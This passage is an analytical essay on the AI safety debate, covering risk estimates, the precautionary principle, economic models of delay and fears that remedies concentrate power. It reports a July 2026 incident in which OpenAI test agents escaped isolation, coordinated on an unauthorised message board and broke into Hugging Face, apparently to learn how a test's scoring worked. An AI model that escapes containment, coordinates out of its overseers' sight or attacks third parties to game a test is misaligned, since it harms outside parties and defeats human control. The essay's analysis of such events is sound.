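Pinker and Alexander are closer in practice than their tone suggests. Robbins, in a comic review written in the voice of Ayn Rand, observes that both consider AI dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and that he wants careful engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander would also slow AI down by international agreement. The chance of extinction matters mostly to the case for slowing down, because ordinary misuse is reason enough for the measures Pinker wants.

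### Where people predicted harm

Critics often cite a false alarm from February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company was probably too anxious about that model, but the episode doesn't look much like a panic. OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment, admitted that it might be the wrong decision, and changed course within nine months when the harm did not appear. Some of the harm did come later. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns had used its newer models, though they seemed to have gained little audience by doing so.

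*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial relevant to the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. The trial assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, they attempted tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result counts against the view that the chatbots of 2025 would enable novices to do a virologist's work. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that kind of help.

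However, those percentages represent four people against five, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction in success) to 2.62. The trial also can't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what a novice could do with those of late 2026. It should lower estimates of the danger from novices in 2025 a good deal, and of the danger now by rather less.

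An incident in July 2026 strengthened the advocates' case. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, and believed it had isolated them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* says that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

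Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, describes agents that went looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the attack resembles what advocates had been describing for years. The agents needed no malice to attack a real company. They did it because it helped with their assigned task, even though the attack was not part of the assignment. After this, critics can't reasonably say that there is no evidence for loss of control.

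The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so they were already looking for ways into computers. About 500 of them did not take part in the attack, which counts against the idea that every capable system converges on the same conduct, though some may never have had the opportunity. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it learned of the attack. To threaten humanity, a system would have to survive discovery, support itself without its makers, and have both a reason and the means to kill people on a vast scale. The agents showed no sign of meeting any of these conditions.

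Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford and was Mounk's guest, considers extinction by AI about as likely as an alien invasion, which he can't rule out but doesn't worry about. He thinks the idea comes mainly from science fiction. The comparison has been weaker since July, when an AI broke into a company's computers. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses another break-in, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He thinks the real danger is mundane and believes the laboratories are making it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. He may well be right that they have neglected ordinary security. But AI safety advocates also want agents to be better controlled, and a cybersecurity failure can also be a failure to control an agent.

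### What experts estimate

Neither trials nor incidents can be used to estimate the chance of extinction, so people turn to experts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the press has deferred far too much to experts inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable", and the stunned interviewer replied only "Wow".

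*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in the autumn of 2023. They wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15 per cent replied, or 2,778 people. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others answered a narrower question about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent.

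The second question covers only some of the cases included in the first, so its answer should have been lower. It was higher, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. The 5 per cent figure also covers disempowerment, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone. Only 15 per cent of the researchers replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so than those who were busy and unworried.

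People with good forecasting records are much less worried than specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, for a tournament. The median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer. When the institute checked their short-range predictions three years later, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Participants' accuracy on those questions had no clear connection with how much they feared extinction, so the check did not show which group to trust.

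Many specialists also haven't heard the arguments. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried knew the least about such ideas. Perhaps reading the arguments makes people worried, or perhaps people who are already worried go looking for them. All three surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face.

Some sceptics reject any attempt to put odds on an AI catastrophe. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat and changed sides after reading the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch holds that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, so odds on anything that depends on them are prophecy. If he is right, the advocates' numbers are worthless, but nobody can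 know that the danger is negligible either.

### Why a clean record settles so little

People can only ever observe a past in which humanity survived, so the absence of past extinctions is poor evidence about a new way of causing one. A few years without catastrophe would not help much either. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Hubinger's view, taken as a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, and the view that the chance is practically zero. If the decade passes safely, her confidence in the second view should rise, by Bayes's rule, from 50 per cent to only about 53. If the first view had put the chance at 90 per cent, her confidence in the second should rise to about 91.

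Zvi Mowshowitz has warned that people will use an uneventful 2027 to discredit everyone who thought catastrophe might come that year. He accepts that these forecasters should lose some credibility, and compares this to the credibility the pollster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance of winning, while others put Clinton's chances at 99 per cent.

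Mowshowitz is right about the arithmetic, but a forecast that loses so little credibility when it fails is hard to test, and Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is fair. Advocates can't offer extinction as the test, but they can say what they expect to see before it. If loss of control is a serious prospect, capable agents should keep getting round restrictions when it helps them, and should get better at it as they improve. If several generations of stronger models stopped doing this, in tests they could not recognise as tests, advocates ought to lower their estimates, and they could say now by how much. If a larger version of Hong's trial found that current models did not help novices, advocates should drop any restriction whose only justification was that novices might build a virus.

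Some advocates already work this way, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2. Yudkowsky's position is harder to test. He called for a worldwide ban in 2023, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is about systems that nobody has built, so good behaviour by weaker ones can do little to refute it. He may still be right, but people who don't already share his premises cannot find out in time, and they can reasonably ask for more evidence before they accept a ban.

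Pinker admits that he misjudged what the models would be able to do and how carelessly companies would release them. Both mistakes led him to underrate the danger. A sceptic with that record should be as ready as any advocate to say which behaviour, in which kind of system, would change his mind about the rest of his position.

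## The claim that safety is treated as an absolute

Avoiding a real danger can require giving up too much. Critics say AI safety advocates forget this, and that once they have established that AI might do terrible harm, they stop asking what would be lost by preventing it. Lukianoff and Haidt defined safetyism on campus as a similar refusal to make trade-offs. Lawyers have argued about the same issue for decades in debates over the precautionary principle.

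### Weak and strong precaution

People can mean very different things by the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), argues that no reasonable person could object to weak versions like this one. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. Sunstein thinks the weak version is still worth stating, because private groups tend to demand unambiguous evidence of harm before they accept a rule. In a poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

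Strong versions go much further. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop the activity. Sunstein borrows a scale from Richard Stewart, another legal scholar. At the mild end, uncertainty doesn't prevent regulation. Further along, regulators add a margin of safety or require the best available technology. At the far end, they prohibit the activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds a version that requires anyone who exposes others to a possible danger to tell them what is known about it.

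Advocates have proposed measures all along this scale. A duty to publish test results is a form of disclosure, while a licence requirement prohibits training a model until the developer satisfies the regulator. The 2023 pause letter and *AI Risk Skepticism* both put the burden of proof on developers, so they belong near the strong end. The charge of absolutism has some basis in those two texts, but it is hard to see how it applies to a duty to publish test results.

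### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein rejects the strong version because he thinks it gives no guidance. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. A regulator who blocks an AI model because nobody can prove it harmless can't prove that blocking it is harmless either, since the model might have helped to find a drug. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. Both habits would favour caution about AI, because nobody can identify the patients who die when a drug is never discovered.

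Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof has the practical benefit of requiring firms to research the risks of what they sell. That is a good argument in the case of AI, where the developer knows more about a model than anyone else and can study it at the lowest cost. But it supports making developers investigate and report, not banning a model until they have proved something that nobody could prove.

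Sunstein is much more sympathetic to precaution where a catastrophe is possible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it then makes sense to guard against the worst outcome. People sometimes underrate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, which is its size multiplied by its probability. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A power to inspect AI models and halt training would be such an option, because it would cost money to set up but would not commit anyone to using it.

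Eighteen years later, Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) considered AI directly. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is when people know the possible outcomes but not their odds. One rule for such cases is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers, the first of which brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second.

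Gardiner took three conditions for using the rule from John Rawls: the odds must be unknown, the bad outcome must be unacceptable, and the person choosing must care little about the gains lost by being cautious. He adds that the threat must be realistic. With AI, the odds are arguably unknown and extinction is plainly unacceptable, but people care a great deal about the gains. Sunstein warns that maximin is problematic when avoiding the worst case would eliminate large benefits or possible "miracles", or would create uncertain risks of its own.

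Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing the odds. Sunstein says they should adopt a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million if its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. That method fails when the losses could include extinction, the gains could reach trillions of dollars, and nobody can assign a probability to either. Sunstein has no answer for those cases, and he describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

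### What a year's delay would cost

Critics say that nobody counts the lives and wealth lost by delaying AI. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress, for instance, complains that advocates want too much safety too soon and aren't weighing massive benefits against the risks.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that faster AI would prevent either 10 or 50 per cent of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. At 10 per cent, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). At 50 per cent, the delay would mean 30 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance by more than 0.375 points.

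Whether a year could make that much difference depends on how large the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent should favour the delay if it removes more than 1/130 of the danger on the lower estimate of AI's benefits, or more than about 1/27 on the higher estimate. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 0.38 per cent. At that probability, the delay would have to remove a fifth of the danger on the lower estimate and practically all of it on the higher one. These two people could value lives in the same way and still disagree about the delay, without either of them treating safety as sacred.

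The example counts deaths, but medicine mostly postpones them, and many of the people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave those it saved ten more years each, while the average person alive today has about forty left, counting years of life would reduce the first threshold from 0.075 points to about 0.019. Delay would do far more harm if AI could abolish ageing and disease altogether. With all 60 million deaths preventable, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

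It also leaves out people who haven't been born. Extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, while a year's delay would harm most of them very little. Anyone who counts them will accept delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

Above all, the example assumes that a year's delay lowers the risk. It may not, if developers spend the year as they would have anyway, or if a less careful competitor uses it to catch up. A delay that leaves the danger unchanged causes deaths without preventing any, however great the danger is.

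### Jones on growth and extinction

AI might make people richer as well as save lives, and in *The AI Dilemma* the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction it would be rational to accept for that wealth. In an earlier working-paper version, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody.

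The society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. To find that point, Jones divides what people would pay for a year of life by what they consume in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The best time to stop is when the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

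How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a number, gamma. When gamma is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether they are poor or rich. When gamma is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, and people get near it quite soon. With a gamma of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10. That takes forty years, during which the society runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a gamma of 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, and the society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4 per cent risk.

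The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the stopping point is a multiple of 5. Americans have already passed that, so they should never switch the AI on, at any of the three values of gamma that Jones tries. He calls both risk figures "completely made up".

Jones's second model calculates the highest risk worth taking, which removes the need to guess the yearly risk. The society faces a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 per cent a year to a higher rate. Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and one that halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

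| Gamma | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone with a gamma of 3 would therefore refuse a 3 per cent risk of extinction even in exchange for unlimited wealth. That is an ordinary aversion to risk, of a kind that economists assume all the time, though a critic might call it safetyism. The critics have a better argument when they talk about patients than when they talk about growth, as the last column shows. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra wealth does, so if AI would greatly extend lives, a cautious person should accept a risk of more than one in four.

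Jones mentions two omissions that would make his society more careful. His models leave out the possibility that delay might give researchers time to make AI safer. They also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. *The AI Dilemma*, a post by Houlden (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the model for readers who worry about existential risk. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

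### Bostrom on timing

Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make people worry about superintelligence, but his latest paper on it, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but he will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them.

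In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have an average of forty years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This result concerns average lifespans under generous assumptions, and he isn't recommending such a gamble. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

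Bostrom's next model adds the option of waiting and calculates the best delay. If launching superintelligence today carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction, and safety research cut that risk by a tenth each year, his formula would give a delay of about eight months.

However, the result depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year because that matches an average of forty remaining years. In a world of 8 billion people, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. With the real death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years, or slightly less if one allows for ageing.

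Bostrom's later models add other realistic assumptions. Discounting the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and so does assuming that people dislike gambling with their lives. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor shortens it, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system directly. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

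He does not support every kind of pause. People might pause too early, find it pointless, and refuse to do it again when it mattered. The work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids some of these problems because it is short and begins only once a powerful new model exists. In the hypothetical example where AI prevents a tenth of all deaths, delaying all of its benefits for that long would result in 1 to 1.5 million more deaths. To be worth it, the wait would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.012 to 0.018 percentage points.

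In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He had shown in 2003 that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. When a LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, the reply was that it didn't give Bostrom's considered view of everything that matters. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless finds the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Critics of AI safety who cite the paper should say that it leaves out future people, and safety advocates who dismiss it should say what they would tell a patient who can't wait.

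### What advocates write

Many advocates do make trade-offs. Toner says that the people she knows in AI safety think in bets, and some of their writing supports this. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the risk from launching a superintelligence with the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be "a rational gamble for humanity".

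Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually. They would give up an enormous amount in the meantime because they think the alternative is almost certain death. Anyone who shared that estimate would probably do the same, including most of the critics.

The charge does fit one kind of argument. Suppose that for every person now alive, a thousand more will live in the future if humanity survives. A year's delay that leads to 6 million deaths would then be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of extinction by less than one in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so an advocate who reasons this way could justify almost any delay by saying that it might help a little, however many patients died as a result. Although the calculation doesn't include a rule that safety comes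 first, it has the same effect in practice.

Jones's model has the same feature. The more weight his society gives to the future, the less risk it should take for wealth, and the tolerable risk falls to zero as it stops discounting the future. If AI also makes lives longer, his result reverses and the tolerable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because future people would live longer too. But the model assumes that society must use the AI now or never. If it could wait for a safer one, future people would get the longer lives anyway, and the argument for taking the risk now would be much weaker.

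Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* makes the case for waiting, using molecular nanotechnology as its example. If the technology works, people can have it for billions of years, so "there's no hurry". The essay bases this on expected value and explicitly not on the precautionary principle. The claim that there is no hurry may be right for humanity as a whole, but it is plainly false for someone with a year to live, and critics are entitled to object when advocates write as if only humanity as a whole mattered.

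People can also use very small probabilities to argue against delay. A long pause might raise the chance of extinction by one in a million, for example by starting a war over suspected cheating or by postponing a defence against some new disease. Anyone who would forbid the technology because of such small risks also has reason to forbid the pause. This is Sunstein's objection again, and it still applies when the probabilities are multiplied by the number of future people. An advocate of a pause can answer it only by arguing that the pause would reduce risk by enough to estimate.

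Most prominent advocates do argue that, putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent or higher. At those odds, a useful delay can pass the test in the made-up example even without counting future generations. Many critics believe these estimates are far too high. If they are right, the advocates have misjudged the size of the risk rather than the value of safety.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suggests that the estimates differ so much because physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much destructive potential lies hidden in nature, which many economists lack, while economists understand scarcity better. He also explains why advocates struggle to give sceptics the detailed proof they reasonably want. Any route to catastrophe that people can describe today did not take a superhuman mind to discover, and people who think of a convincing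 one are usually reluctant to publish it.

### Crawford's alternative

Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, rejected the choice between safetyism and its opposite. He is enthusiastic about technology but regards safety as one of the things that progress produces. He cites the containment structures around nuclear reactors as part of the reason nobody died in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He regrets that American regulators also adopted a system of review and approval that gave them no incentive to balance costs against benefits. He wants good safety engineering for AI without a regulator of that kind, and he opposes both a pause and central control.

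One of Crawford's readers objects that nobody holds the view he criticizes, since even the keenest supporters of AI want some safety. Crawford concedes that he should have said many of them treat *concern* about safety as the enemy. That is a fair description of Andreessen's manifesto. Crawford's distinction is more useful than the word "safetyism" because it focuses on whether a rule requires anyone to weigh its drawbacks against the harm it prevents. An agency could be required to make that comparison and still have the power to refuse a licence.

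Another reader doubts that safety engineering can be done in advance, because nobody can predict the real risks. This is too pessimistic for present AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, engineers know that they need to isolate agents under test more securely and monitor what the agents send each other. The doubt is more serious for superintelligence. The designers of containment structures knew what happens when a reactor core overheats, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a system that doesn't yet exist. If that knowledge comes only once such a system is ready for study, as Bostrom expects, engineers may need the kind of pause that Crawford opposes.

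## The claim that the remedies concentrate control

Somebody would have to enforce any pause in AI development, and whoever did would decide what everyone else could build. Many critics fear that power more than they fear AI. Their best argument comes from a 1998 book about subjects such as free trade, immigration and suburban sprawl.

### Dynamism and stasis

In *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel, then the editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the most important division in politics was now between supporters of "stasis" and supporters of "dynamism", rather than between left and right. By her account, supporters of stasis want a controlled, uniform society that changes only when a central authority permits it. Some of them long for a pre-industrial past and others for a future planned by officials, so they make odd allies. The conservative Pat Buchanan and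 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, for example, both opposed international trade. Supporters of dynamism want an open-ended society in which people experiment under predictable rules and nobody knows in advance what will work. Postrel told C-SPAN that her title alludes to Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, and that her book is also about the open society.

Enthusiasts for progress still use Postrel's book. Kiesling (2024) reports in *Progress and Its Enemies* that Postrel presented the book's ideas at a Berkeley conference that Jason Crawford's institute co-sponsored. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who together demand restrictions on AI, would fit into her list of odd allies.

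Dynamism still needs rules. Postrel gives five features of good ones, which Toner lists in her essay of May 2025 on AI safety. In slightly plainer words, dynamist rules:

1. let people, alone or in groups, act on what they know;
2. apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways;
3. allow commitments that others can understand, believe and enforce, and that last;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
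5. set up a framework within which people can create more specific rules of their own, which compete with each other.

Contract law has most of these features, since it enforces agreements without dictating their terms. Postrel's examples of stasis include laws against working at home and systems that require people to justify new ideas to boards and commissions.

### Surveillance, single projects and licences

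Toner rejects the "safetyist" label, but she thinks Postrel's contrast explains what critics dislike about AI safety. She objects to some of the field's policies, and to a common assumption that only control from the top can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology, though she doesn't consider the whole field stasist.

Her clearest example is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom that is probably her least favourite on existential risk. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, somebody would eventually use one, and police who responded afterwards would be too late to prevent the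 destruction. He concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention exists.

Toner can't tell how far Bostrom is recommending this and how far he is only exploring a premise. Asked what she would do instead, she says that if there are black balls, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She also says that people in AI safety pay too little attention to the harm their solutions would do if there are no black balls. She thinks many dangerous inventions are dark grey, with a risk that depends partly on social conditions. Her point about unnecessary harm is the strongest, because everyone would have to live under the surveillance whether or not a black ball ever turned up. Her fatalism is less persuasive, since Bostrom's argument is that surveillance might work.

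AI doesn't yet require surveillance like this. Developers train frontier models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so a government could inspect those buildings and track sales of specialised chips without watching the whole population. If people could one day train dangerous models on cheap hardware, inspecting a few buildings would no longer be enough, and a government that relied on control alone would need something much closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

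Toner also criticises the preference for few leading AI projects, but there are some reasons for it. "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper that models teams racing to build AI, concluded that having fewer teams is safer, because teams under less competitive pressure have less reason to skimp on safety. A few projects could also agree to slow down more easily than many, and a regulator would have fewer to inspect. But a single project would have no rivals to expose its mistakes, and employees who objected to its methods would have no other project to join.

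People in some AI safety circles ask each other for a "theory of victory", an account of how everything ends well. Most of the theories Toner has heard involve a single project building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), and they usually put off the question of what happens next. This is a serious gap, because by then the people running the winning project might be too powerful for anyone to overrule.

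Another stasist habit is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay Toner proposed relying instead on an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first frontier model that can do something dangerous and the arrival of cheap models that can do it too. Society can use that time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the new models could break into. Her approach suits hacking well, because the same models can help defenders find the weaknesses, but it would suit a weapon with no known defence much less well.

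The most direct control proposed was a licence to train AI models. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. That July "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out how governments might regulate the most capable models. Toner notes that the paper presented licensing as only one of several options, though it briefly became the standard remedy.

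### From gatekeepers to tyrants

Peter Thiel, an early investor in OpenAI and a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that an Antichrist could take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk. According to New Humanist, when a 2024 report suggested a worldwide system for monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models, he also called it a blueprint for totalitarianism that could track every keystroke on every computer.

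The remark about keystrokes is an exaggeration, since counting the chips in a large data centre doesn't require reading what people type. But Thiel isn't alone in worrying about such a system. The report itself warned that it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

New Humanist makes a more careful version of the argument, in which frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and keep them after the fear has passed. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly", and speed leaves little time for public debate. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes without a vote in Parliament or Congress, though at first these bodies could only make recommendations. The European Union's AI Act went through a parliament and gives people a right to complain, but it has no expiry date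 to force legislators to reconsider it. New Humanist wants laws on AI to be transparent, proportionate and open to challenge, a more practical test than whether their supporters resemble tyrants.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compares effective altruists who warn of doom to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed a special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. Sankar (2026) calls them "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press. The editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings of catastrophe that they had just published, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. In a post on X that Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE, Sankar allowed for one difference, which is that the old vanguard claimed to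 know the inevitable course of history, while the new one claims to know humanity's probable course. He thinks both conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

The comparison to Leninism has some force against people who want one project to build superintelligence and decide afterwards what to do with it. It is much weaker against people who ask Congress for a law. Lenin's party seized power and banned its rivals, whereas courts can strike down a statute and a later majority can repeal it. Ordinary governments also let experts restrict other people, as when an aviation authority grounds a faulty airliner, so such restrictions alone don't make a policy Leninist.

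Sankar also offers the public a choice between two visions of AI. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he said that effective altruists are obsessed with creating a "machine god", and that the practical alternative is to use AI to create jobs and prosperity. These two options leave out advocates who want to ban superintelligence so that nobody builds a "machine god", and who could share his enthusiasm for practical uses of AI.

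He made a better argument in October. According to Outlook India's *'AI Researchers Have Started Smoking, Believing AI Will Cure Cancer'*, he told CBS that stories of AI ending humanity and stories of AI creating a utopia both leave ordinary people with no say in what happens. Advocates who talk as if superintelligence were inevitable do encourage that sense of powerlessness. But Dario Amodei bases his proposals on the view that the danger depends on human choices, and even Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic of them, asks governments to impose a ban.

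### How AI could end an open society

Critics who value an open society also have a reason to worry about AI itself. Toner thinks dynamism has to include human agency, although Postrel doesn't write about this directly. In Toner's view, an economy full of inventions wouldn't be dynamic if most people had no part in it, and it would be even less so if AI systems ran it and humans were dead or powerless. Toner describes three ways people could lose their agency: some people could use AI to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humanity could gradually give up control.

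The danger of a person using AI to seize power doesn't depend on any theory about AI systems' own goals. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with enough capable AI could do without many of them. A single national project, or a company with a large lead and no outside supervision, might give someone that opportunity, so the remedy some advocates preferred could help bring about a seizure of power.

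Many advocates now accept this. Toner says that lists of existential risks from AI increasingly include concentration of power, and she partly credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of "AI 2027" and had been circulating an essay on the subject within the field since mid-2024. People in AI safety had discussed permanent totalitarianism before then, but she thinks they didn't see it as a reason to distrust centralised remedies until fairly recently. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher outside the field, goes further and considers centralised power a worse danger than a misaligned superintelligence. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded Toner's essay as a course reading under the title *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*. This is some evidence against calling the movement a vanguard, since it gives its students a critique of its own policies.

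However, Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban would still require states to track chips and force others to comply for as long as it lasted. A ban also would not preserve society as it is. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on an online forum, points out that existing AI systems would go on spreading disinformation and automating jobs. If progress stopped, society would also lose some of the productivity gains that could pay for a basic income.

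### A licence compared with a published plan

Toner finds that several popular proposals fit Postrel's rules well. Transparency and whistleblower protections give people information to act on, make promises easier to check and help critics. Outside audits make companies' promises more credible, and auditors could develop detailed standards under a general law. She also favours open models, which anyone can download and modify, though she wants some precautions before a company releases a frontier model this way.

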